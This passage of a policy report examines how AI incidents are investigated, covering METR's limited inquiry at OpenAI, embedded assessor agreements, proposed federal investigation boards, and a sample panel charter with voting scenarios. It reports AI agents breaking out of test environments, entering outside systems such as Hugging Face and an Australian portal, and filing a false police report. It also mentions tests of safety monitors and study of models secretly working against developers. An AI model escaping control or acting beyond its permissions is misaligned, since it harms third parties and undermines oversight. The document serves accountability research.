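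Governments can also act without the company's consent. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest that allegation in court. A lawsuit may force a company to produce documents, but its purpose is to decide whether the company broke the law. A serious technical failure may involve no violation, and a company being sued has good reason to say as little as possible about what went wrong.

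### What METR wanted

On July 28, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a framework for investigating such incidents. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Its proposed questions included what the agents did, what motivated them, how training shaped those motives and whether the company's planned fixes would work.

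| What METR's framework asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Full transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 30% of the relevant activity at first, and over 90% from mid-August |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
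| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site over less than three weeks |

METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner, as the one at OpenAI did. But nobody outside OpenAI could require the fuller inquiry to follow.

The framework also leaves open who decides which incidents are serious enough. There are too many to investigate them all in depth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which companies' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If three people spent six days on site for each, the investigations would take 792 days of work, or more than three years for one person. Without agreed severity criteria or an outside panel, the companies are likely to choose which incidents to investigate.

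By early October METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organizations' systems. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report from the following weeks but no findings from the incident inquiry as of November 5. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so the delay is not suspicious in itself. Until findings appear, readers cannot judge whether Anthropic allowed a broader inquiry than OpenAI did.

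Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders more time for planned tests than OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face inquiry. In work published in March, a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, conducted by one METR employee and one Redwood employee. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Companies can prepare for a planned test, whereas an incident inquiry comes when their staff are busiest, but the tests show that three weeks of access is feasible.

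### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
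|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| Goodfire | How models behave during training runs | "Deep access"; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
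| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR's subject is therefore close to one the Hugging Face investigators had to leave out.

The agreements are an improvement in some respects. OpenAI says it will give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce commits to giving independent insights to the public as well as to OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

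Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. These restrictions would matter a great deal in an incident inquiry because investigators can request only the records they know about, and they often learn of others from casual conversations or messages between colleagues.

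Apollo's terms are especially awkward for potential whistleblowers. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a manager would have to expect the company to find out.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. It also pointed out that this kind of work has no standards yet, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Those are fair points about a pilot, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant assessors' requests for more access.

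Mother Jones argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over much of what assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, so it is not a neutral critic, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' and assessors' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, in which METR ideally wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was more generous. He welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors, but concluded that the access fell short of what Altman had pledged.

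Anthropic promised broader access but chose a less independent first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An incident panel member with similar ties would have to withdraw from a case about Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, and it acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

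Investigators can probably get funding more easily than permission. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate AI incidents. That would pay for many inquiries, but METR would still need permission to carry them out.

Embedded assessors could make a later inquiry easier, because they would already know the company's systems and people. But OpenAI's four agreements cover subjects chosen in advance. If a different kind of incident happened during Transluce's six weeks, its staff would presumably need new permission to investigate. An incident clause in every agreement could fix this by automatically extending the assessors' stay after a serious event and giving them access to the relevant records.

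### Security, trade secrets and speed

Companies have good reason to limit what outsiders can see, because a person with an employee's access could leak a model or be hacked. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Such risks are a good reason to make investigators work on the company's premises and equipment, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but not to let the company choose their questions. A narrow question is no safer than a broad one if the same people work in the same secure room.

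Trade secrets are harder to handle, because details of how a company trains its models may be both commercially valuable and the best evidence of why an incident happened. OpenAI removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Removing such details from a published report is easier to defend than withholding them from investigators, who need to see them to tell readers whether the omissions matter. Chemical weapons inspections depend on a similar compromise between secrecy and access.

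Speed, the companies' third concern, came up at OpenAI. On August 3 the investigators proposed a broader set of data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They were willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose the faster option, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct. By August 15, 12 days after the proposal, it had nevertheless supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts, which substantially changed the report.

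A quick, partial report can still be useful, especially if other companies' systems have the same weakness. A charter could require a short factual report within a month and a longer inquiry into the causes afterward. The company should not be able to cancel the longer inquiry because the short report has satisfied the press.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives another reason for inviting outsiders, which is that their assessments "protect against blind spots". If that is the goal, a company should want investigators to ask questions it had not thought of. Asking them is much harder under an agreement that fixes the questions and interviewees in advance.

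### Board committees and the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord.

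An outside auditor could check whether a company reports its incidents properly, which would help expose the ones it keeps quiet. But an auditor hired to check reporting controls may have no authority to investigate an incident. If the company can also replace its auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be cautious as an evaluator who hopes to be invited back.

Directors on a board committee generally have a legal right to see their company's records, whereas METR has to negotiate access. But they are less independent than METR, because they are responsible for the company's interests and may have approved the decisions that led to an incident. The opening vote matters again here, because a committee that votes for an inquiry can usually make the staff cooperate.

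OpenAI announced in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay the release of a model. This power gives the committee a strong means of getting answers from executives, but it does not require the committee to investigate incidents, many of which happen during testing or after release.

The makeup of OpenAI's board mattered when it removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The board had three outside directors and three insiders, who were Altman, company president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. A majority required four of the six votes, so the outside directors could not remove Altman without an insider's vote. Sutskever voted with them, and the board announced the removal on November 17.

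If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's board would have split 3–3 and Altman would have kept his job. The same split would have blocked an inquiry into his conduct. Even with Altman excluded from the vote, Brockman and Sutskever could have blocked the inquiry together if it still needed four votes. The three outside directors could have opened it alone only if the threshold had also dropped to three, a majority of the remaining five.

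The vote to remove Altman did not settle the matter. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within days the company agreed to bring him back. Two of the three outside directors lost their seats in the settlement. Some House Republicans similarly lost their seats on the ethics committee after it acted against Tom DeLay. An incident panel also risks losing members over how it votes if they work for the company or the company can dismiss them at will.

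Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report that directors appointed by the trust held a majority of Anthropic's board by July 2026. Under a simple majority rule, those directors could open an inquiry even if all the others objected. But Yoshino and Lemos also note that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve one-year terms and that shareholders can override some of its decisions. Depending on who controls reappointment, a trustee who must seek it every year may hesitate to support an investigation that the company dislikes.

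### Meta's Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people can post. They want AI companies to create similar bodies with funding that the companies cannot withdraw, fixed terms for members, removal only for cause, published reasons, and a "duty to act".

Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, the Oversight Board controls its own caseload. Its members, rather than Meta, choose which users' appeals to hear, and Meta can refer other cases to them. An AI company could copy this by having five outside members choose which incidents to investigate. If three votes were enough to open an inquiry, three members would have to withhold their votes to block one, and the company would have no vote. A duty to act could go further by requiring the panel to take any case that met a published standard, though somebody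 would still have to judge whether a case met it.

Meta must comply with the Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up, and the Board has issued more than 200 decisions. The Board has also made more than 300 broader, non-binding recommendations, and by its count Meta has adopted about three-quarters of them in whole or in part. This suggests a company can tolerate an outside body it does not control day to day. It is weaker evidence of how much the body changes the company, because a partial adoption may leave out the most burdensome part, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway.

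The Oversight Board's approach would be harder to apply to AI incidents. To decide whether Meta should have removed a post, the Board mainly needs the post, its context and Meta's rules. An incident panel may need thousands of transcripts, an unreleased model and interviews with the people who trained it. Even if the panel could choose its own cases, the company would hold most of the evidence. The panel's contract with the company would have to guarantee access to that evidence before an incident happened, because afterward the company would know what it stood to lose by agreeing.

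## Proposed public boards for AI incidents

A contract like that binds only the companies that sign it, but a law could require every AI company to hand over evidence after an incident. In autumn 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would create public boards to investigate cyberattacks, including those carried out by AI agents.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first proposal, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, in September. The bill responds to break-ins by AI agents from several companies, including the attack on Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) explains in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that AI companies largely control the investigation of such incidents. Markey argues that the public cannot depend on companies "with little incentive to disclose their failures."

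Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on November 18. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The table compares the two boards as Infosecurity Magazine, ExecutiveGov and Johnson describe them. "Not reported" marks points that these sources don't cover but the bills may.

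| | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Not reported | Five, with five-year terms |
| Who chooses them | Not reported | The President, with Senate confirmation |
| Party limits | Not reported | At most three from one party |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Yes, but details not reported | Not reported |
| Who may propose a case | Not reported | Not reported |
| Votes needed to open an inquiry | A majority | Not reported |
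| Quorum | Not reported | Not reported |
| Power to issue subpoenas | Not reported | Yes |
| Power to punish or assign liability | No | No |
| Publication | Criteria for selecting incidents | Findings and recommendations |

Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board can open an investigation only by majority vote, so no incident triggers one automatically. Markey's bill directs its board to examine major incidents, near misses and failures of government oversight. That could amount to a duty to investigate, but somebody would still have to decide which incidents were major.

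### How few members could block

The number of members needed to block an inquiry on the ROOT CAUSE board depends on the board's size and on whether the required majority counts vacant seats. The table gives this number for boards of several sizes, up to the 20-member limit in the government's 2023 draft for the Cyber Safety Review Board.

| Seats | Blocking group at full strength | Two vacancies, majority of all seats | Two vacancies, majority of sitting members |
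|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If a five-member board still needs three votes to open an inquiry when two seats are vacant, each remaining member has a veto. Two vacancies would hardly matter on a board of 20.

The first row would apply to Markey's board if it also decided by majority. If all five seats were filled, a party holding three would control every vote on opening an inquiry. If two of that party's members left and the rule counted only sitting members, the two members who had been in the minority would gain control.

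The party limit would allow independents to hold seats, as the Federal Election Commission's does. A President could give the other two seats to independents who share the administration's views, if the Senate agreed. The President also runs the agencies whose failures the board would examine. Five-year terms would help protect members from pressure only if the President could not remove them early.

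If the terms are staggered, with one seat opening each year, a new President could turn the other party's 3–2 majority into one for their own party in one to three years. It would take one year if the first seat to open belonged to the majority, and three if both minority seats opened first. If all five terms end together, the whole board could change at once, or have no members while the Senate considered the replacements.

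Markey's board would start with every seat vacant, so a delay like the Senate's over the latest Federal Election Commission nominees would leave it unable to investigate anything. If opening a case took three votes, the board could open its first once three members had taken office, but only if all three agreed.

A deadline can also favor a company, as another bill from November shows. The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An investigations board with no deadline would favor the company in much the same way.

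### Is a majority vote justified?

Luttrell has called cyber "the next phase in the evolution of warfare," which is a reason to act quickly but does not explain why half the board should be able to block an inquiry. The most likely arguments for the rule are that the board would have few investigators and that politicians might misuse it.

The first concern is real. Gottheimer has urged Congress to ensure CISA has enough staff and money for its existing work, and Senate appropriators have sought more funding and protection for its staffing. A companion to the ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a trial program at CISA to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. That would help, though specialists from AI companies might have to withdraw from the cases they understand best.

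Holding a separate majority vote on each incident is a poor way to allocate investigators. Suppose the staff can handle four inquiries a year and ten incidents meet the board's criteria. The members might vote to investigate all ten or none. If they instead rank the ten and investigate the top four, they use all their staff and cannot turn every incident down. A majority could still rank an embarrassing incident last every year, so the board might let the outvoted members choose one of the four.

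The fear of political misuse is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The administration may have had good reasons, but a company that had just been through this would understandably want some protection before the government also gained the power to investigate it.

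Requiring a majority keeps a chair or another single official from opening an inquiry alone. It offers much less protection against a party that holds three of five seats. Suppose an incident would embarrass one party because it involves an agency the party runs or a company close to it. The table uses the same invented probabilities as the earlier comparison of thresholds. It treats the embarrassed party as the target's side and assumes that members vote independently.

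| Votes needed | Party the inquiry would embarrass | Sound complaint opens | Unfounded complaint opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | The one with three seats | 41% | 1.5% |
| Three of five | The one with two seats | 82% | 14% |
| Two of five | The one with three seats | 90% | 28% |
| Two of five | The one with two seats | 98% | 51% |

Under majority rule, a sound complaint is twice as likely to open an inquiry when it threatens the smaller party, and an unfounded one is about nine times as likely. The rule therefore protects the larger party better, even though the smaller one has more to fear from misuse. Requiring only two votes nearly removes the difference for sound complaints but leads to many more needless inquiries into both parties.

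A needless inquiry by one of these boards should do less harm than one by an ethics committee, because neither board could punish anyone or assign legal liability. It would still take up engineers' time and might frighten customers. Private lawyers could also use a damaging report in a lawsuit, unless the law kept it out of court. Companies would have a fair case for that protection, which would address their concern more directly than requiring more votes to open an inquiry.

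The published selection criteria in the ROOT CAUSE Act could discourage selective investigation more than the majority vote could. Outsiders struggled to understand why the Cyber Safety Review Board did not review the SolarWinds attack. With published criteria, they could at least check whether an incident qualified.

The criteria limit the members' discretion if the board must investigate every qualifying incident or explain in public why it will not. But if qualifying only makes an incident eligible for a vote, the criteria give the board another ground for refusal without removing any. The requirement for a majority vote before every investigation suggests the second reading. The bill's regular congressional oversight could partly make up for this if the board had to send Congress a list of every qualifying incident it declined, with the votes.

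### What the boards could investigate

Both boards would concentrate on cybersecurity. If a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions or helped someone plan a biological attack, neither board would have an obvious reason to investigate unless the incident also involved a security breach. An AI incident panel with a general mandate would cover much more.

Even some break-ins might fall outside their mandates. In September OpenAI confirmed that in June its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said the company did not tell his government until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox.

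An incident panel should ask why the discovery and the warning took so long. But the ROOT CAUSE Act covers incidents that affect American organizations, and the victim here was Australian. Markey's bill covers federal civilian systems and others, particularly those that support critical infrastructure, so a foreign government's portal would not fit easily. Either board might get around this by treating OpenAI's own failure as the incident. A clearer rule would cover any serious incident involving an AI system that an American company developed or ran, wherever the victim was.

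Markey's board could also examine near misses, such as a narrowly averted unauthorized attack by an AI agent. Organizations and individuals could report these voluntarily, and the reports would be anonymized, according to ExecutiveGov. Anonymity should encourage candor, and a board that received many similar reports could spot a common weakness before it caused harm. But an anonymized report may leave investigators with no company to question. If the board used its subpoena power to find out who had written one, people would probably stop reporting.

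Subpoenas are the biggest practical advantage of Markey's bill. The board could use them to seek evidence that a company did not want to provide, whereas the outsiders who investigated OpenAI could see only what it agreed to show them. If each subpoena needed a separate majority vote, however, the board could open an inquiry and then fail to approve the subpoenas it needed. The board would also employ its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, so it would not have to borrow them from the companies it was investigating.

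The ROOT CAUSE board would have a different problem because it would be part of CISA. In June, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to prioritize software repairs by risk. If attackers then got in through a flaw that an agency had left until later, an inquiry would have to examine whether CISA had set the right priorities. Another companion bill would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's role in coordinating security with the technology industry, which it carries out through CISA. Officials who need companies' cooperation every day may be reluctant to help a board that criticizes those companies.

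Starting inside an existing department has advantages, such as staff and access to classified information. DFRLab argued in 2024 that the Cyber Safety Review Board had benefited from being part of Homeland Security and should stay there for now. It also advised lawmakers to consider how that board could later become independent, as the National Transportation Safety Board did when it left the Department of Transportation. If the new board starts inside CISA, its members should at least be able to open a case about CISA without the agency's approval.

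### Bills and state laws that rely on reports

Other proposals would have companies report incidents to the government without creating a panel to investigate them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would give companies 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a company to slow or shut down its system. Defying an emergency order would carry fines of up to $20 million a day. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), companies would also have to preserve forensic records. Those records would help any later inquiry.

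Under this bill, a department would decide whether to act, so no group of members could block action. The department could also choose not to act, and there would be no vote on record.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill's definition of an incident has a gap. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. Agents that escape from a test can damage outsiders as badly as agents that customers use, so the exclusion should end once an agent reaches a system outside the test.

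A separate bill from Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. It would cover attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, as well as the theft of a model's weights, even if no one had been hurt. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Those chairs belong to the majority party, so that party would largely decide whether Congress opened an inquiry.

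The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. That draft would have required the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators and undergo outside audits twice a year. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the two introduced the core of it as a bill within seven weeks. The provisions that Broadband Breakfast describes concern transparency, audits and reporting. Regulators could learn a good deal from these measures, but twice-yearly audits differ from a panel that can decide to investigate a particular failure.

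As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could also make it harder for states to create incident panels. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. A state panel that relied on mandatory reports might lose its main source of cases. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not endorsed her changes by the end of November.

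Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that comes closer to granting investigative power. It would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That would address the main weakness of the OpenAI investigation, but the framework would still need a rule to prevent developers from deciding which incidents are serious.

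Cantwell also wants an emergency line to China, modeled on the Cold War "red phone", for AI incidents that threaten either country. A call could help contain an incident, but the two governments would need a further agreement before either could examine the other's evidence about the cause.

California's newest laws include SB 813, which directs a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. These laws could give a future panel a supply of qualified investigators. However, assessing a model's risks differs from finding out why it failed, and registration does not entitle an auditor to enter a company after an incident. California's incident-reporting law and New York's RAISE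 Act also give officials information they could use to start an inquiry, but a duty to report incidents does not oblige anyone to investigate them.

### When the new Congress arrives

Neither board existed in early December 2026. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them. Lieu hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

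Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This improves the prospects of Markey's bill more than those of the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Republicans introduced as part of a package of four bills. But the ROOT CAUSE Act has a Democratic sponsor, Torres, who could bring it back.

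Passing either would still take Republican votes. Under the Senate's usual rules, 60 senators must agree to end debate on a bill, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Republicans may also doubt the need for a new body. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing the laws it already has.

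Congress can investigate AI incidents without a new law, and the incoming majority seems keen to start. On election night, after someone online suggested televised trials of technology executives, Markey joked about planting new forests to print all the subpoenas. The joke will not reassure companies that fear political investigations. That fear is one reason the board he has proposed, which would assign no fault, might produce more candid testimony than a congressional hearing.

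More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents as they happen. It will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is informal and cannot issue subpoenas, so it will learn only what those contacts choose to share. But it can move quickly, and an opposing party cannot block it with a vote.

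A select committee on AI would have more power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' authority. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has not said whether he supports a joint committee of both chambers. If the majority party held most of the seats on either committee and a majority vote was required to open an inquiry, Democrats could decide alone which incidents to examine, as could Republicans whenever they regained control.

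## A sample charter for an AI incident panel, tested on five cases

No party could control a panel's caseload in this way if three groups shared the seats and none had a majority. The sample charter below divides nine seats equally among company members, outside members and independents. No company or government has adopted it.

### The charter

1. AI companies choose three members, with no more than one from any company. Outside research and public-interest groups choose three. An appointer that the companies do not control chooses three independents.
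2. An inquiry opens without a vote when the chief investigator finds a credible sign of a severe incident. An incident is severe if an AI system contributed to a death or serious injury, entered an outside computer system without permission or escaped its developer's control, or if someone stole a model's weights. Incidents during training, testing and internal use count.
3. Any three members can open any other case within ten days of receiving a complaint. They vote in writing. If fewer than three vote yes, the complaint fails, and the panel publishes the vote and its reasons.
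4. Staff carry out a 30-day preliminary review of every open case. The inquiry then continues unless five members, however many seats are vacant, vote to close it and publish their reasons.
5. If a member has a tie to the company concerned, an alternate from the same group takes the seat for that case. Each group names its alternates in advance, and the appointer settles disputes about ties.
6. Every company that takes part signs a contract, before any incident, listing the records, models and staff that investigators can reach. An arbitrator can enforce it.

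Clause 2 includes tests because California's reporting law did not cover the best-known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Mission Local reported that the law did not cover later break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems either. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that laws cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and recommends independent investigations of the serious ones.

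Who appoints the members matters as much as how many seats there are. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would write incident-reporting guidelines and set auditor qualifications, without government oversight, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If such a body chose the independents, the companies could have six of the nine votes on their side, more than enough to close any case after 30 days.

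If a government appointed the independent members, a new administration could dismiss them, which is how the Cyber Safety Review Board ended. Yoshino and Lemos argue that an oversight body should control its own membership. Under the sample charter, an outside appointer could choose the first three independents, who would then choose their successors. That would protect the seats from companies and politicians, though a group that picks its own successors can become narrow and hard to correct.

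Clause 5 should also define what counts as a tie to a company. Employment and shares obviously count, but free computing time should too, because academic researchers depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Members would have to update their declarations whenever their circumstances changed, since people change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's law, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. The declarations should give amounts and conditions, the kind of detail that Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found missing from a United Nations panel's account of its funding.

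### The votes in each case

The comparison panel has three company members and three outside members. Opening a case always takes four votes. A member with a conflict withdraws, and nobody takes the seat. No case opens automatically, and the panel has no access contract.

Three members can block a case on this six-seat panel. On the sample panel, blocking a case that needs a vote takes seven members, and nobody can block one that opens automatically.

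The example assumes that outside members want an inquiry and company members do not, except in the rival's complaint. The independents vote no at the opening because the file contains little evidence. After the preliminary review, all three independents want to close the rival's complaint and the refusal of access. In the other three cases, two want to continue and one wants to close. The table lists yes votes first.

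| Case | Six-seat panel: vote to open | Sample panel: vote to open | Sample panel: vote to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident at a company with a seat | 3–2, fails | Opens automatically | 4–5, inquiry continues |
| Companies that protect one another | 3–3, fails | 3–6, opens | 4–5, inquiry continues |
| Weak complaint from a rival | 2–3, fails | 3–6, opens | 6–3, inquiry closes |
| Two vacancies and a recusal | Cannot open | 3–4 and opens, or 1–6 and fails | 4–3, inquiry continues |
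| Company that refuses access | 4–2, opens | 3–6, opens | 6–3, inquiry closes |

### An incident at a company with a seat

A company's AI agents leave a test environment and enter a payroll firm's network. Nobody knows yet whether they took anything. On the six-seat panel, the company's member withdraws, the other two company members vote no, and all three outside members vote yes. The motion to open an inquiry fails even though the vote is three to two in favor.

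Under the sample charter, the break-in is a severe incident, so the inquiry opens without a vote. An alternate from another company replaces the member who has a conflict of interest. To close the case after 30 days, the three company members would need the votes of two independent members, but they get only one.

The chief investigator has a lot of power under the sample charter. If the investigator wrongly decides that an event is not severe, any three members can override the decision, but only if they hear about the event. The charter does not specify who hires the investigator. If five members can, a majority that wants few inquiries can hire someone cautious, and no one will be able to tell from the votes on individual cases why so few inquiries open.

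### Companies that protect one another

An AI agent sends the police a false report of a killing. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that its own AI had done something similar in Philadelphia. In the test case, nobody is hurt, so the panel must vote on whether to open an inquiry. The company responsible has no seat on the panel, but the three company members vote no because their own companies may need the same favor later.

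None of them has a direct tie to the company, so the conflict rules do not apply. The six-seat panel splits 3–3 and refuses the case, but on the sample panel, the three outside members open it themselves.

It is uncertain how likely companies are to behave this way. The largest ones already cooperate on safety. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among them to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. But Gomez competes with them, and sharing warnings differs from shielding one another from investigation.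 Still, companies that expect to face the panel again have the same reason for restraint as legislators who judge their colleagues.

The sample panel's rule for closing cases is weaker. Closing a case takes five votes, and the companies hold three. If two outside members rely on the companies for computing time and vote with them, together they can close every case after its preliminary review, even if all three independents object. If closing took six votes, the companies would need a third ally, but any four members could keep a weak case going.

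### A weak complaint from a rival

One AI company complains that a competitor's model is leaking customer data. Both companies have seats on the panel. The only evidence is an anonymous post, and the panel's staff can see an innocent explanation.

The six-seat panel handles this case well. The accused company's member withdraws, the two remaining company members vote yes, and the outside members vote no, so the complaint gets only two of the four votes it needs.

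The sample panel does worse because of its own conflict rule. The rule replaces the accused company's member with an alternate from another AI company, which is also a competitor. Rivals of the accused now hold all three company seats, and their three votes open the case. The outside members and independents close it by 6–3 after 30 days, which the accused company's engineers have spent answering questions. The rival that filed the complaint could file another the next day.

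Clause 5 applies only to ties with the company under investigation, so the complaining company's member can vote. Replacing that member would not help much, since the replacement would work for a competitor too. A better rule would require at least one vote from outside the company seats to open a case brought by a company. This would stop companies from opening an inquiry alone without giving them any new power to block one. Even a sound complaint from a rival would need one outside supporter, which seems reasonable. Competitors are often the first to understand what went wrong, so the panel should not exclude their complaints.

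### Two vacancies and a recusal

Two of the panel's six seats are empty, and one member has a tie to the company concerned. That leaves three members to vote, but opening a case takes four votes, so the panel cannot open this one even if all three agree.

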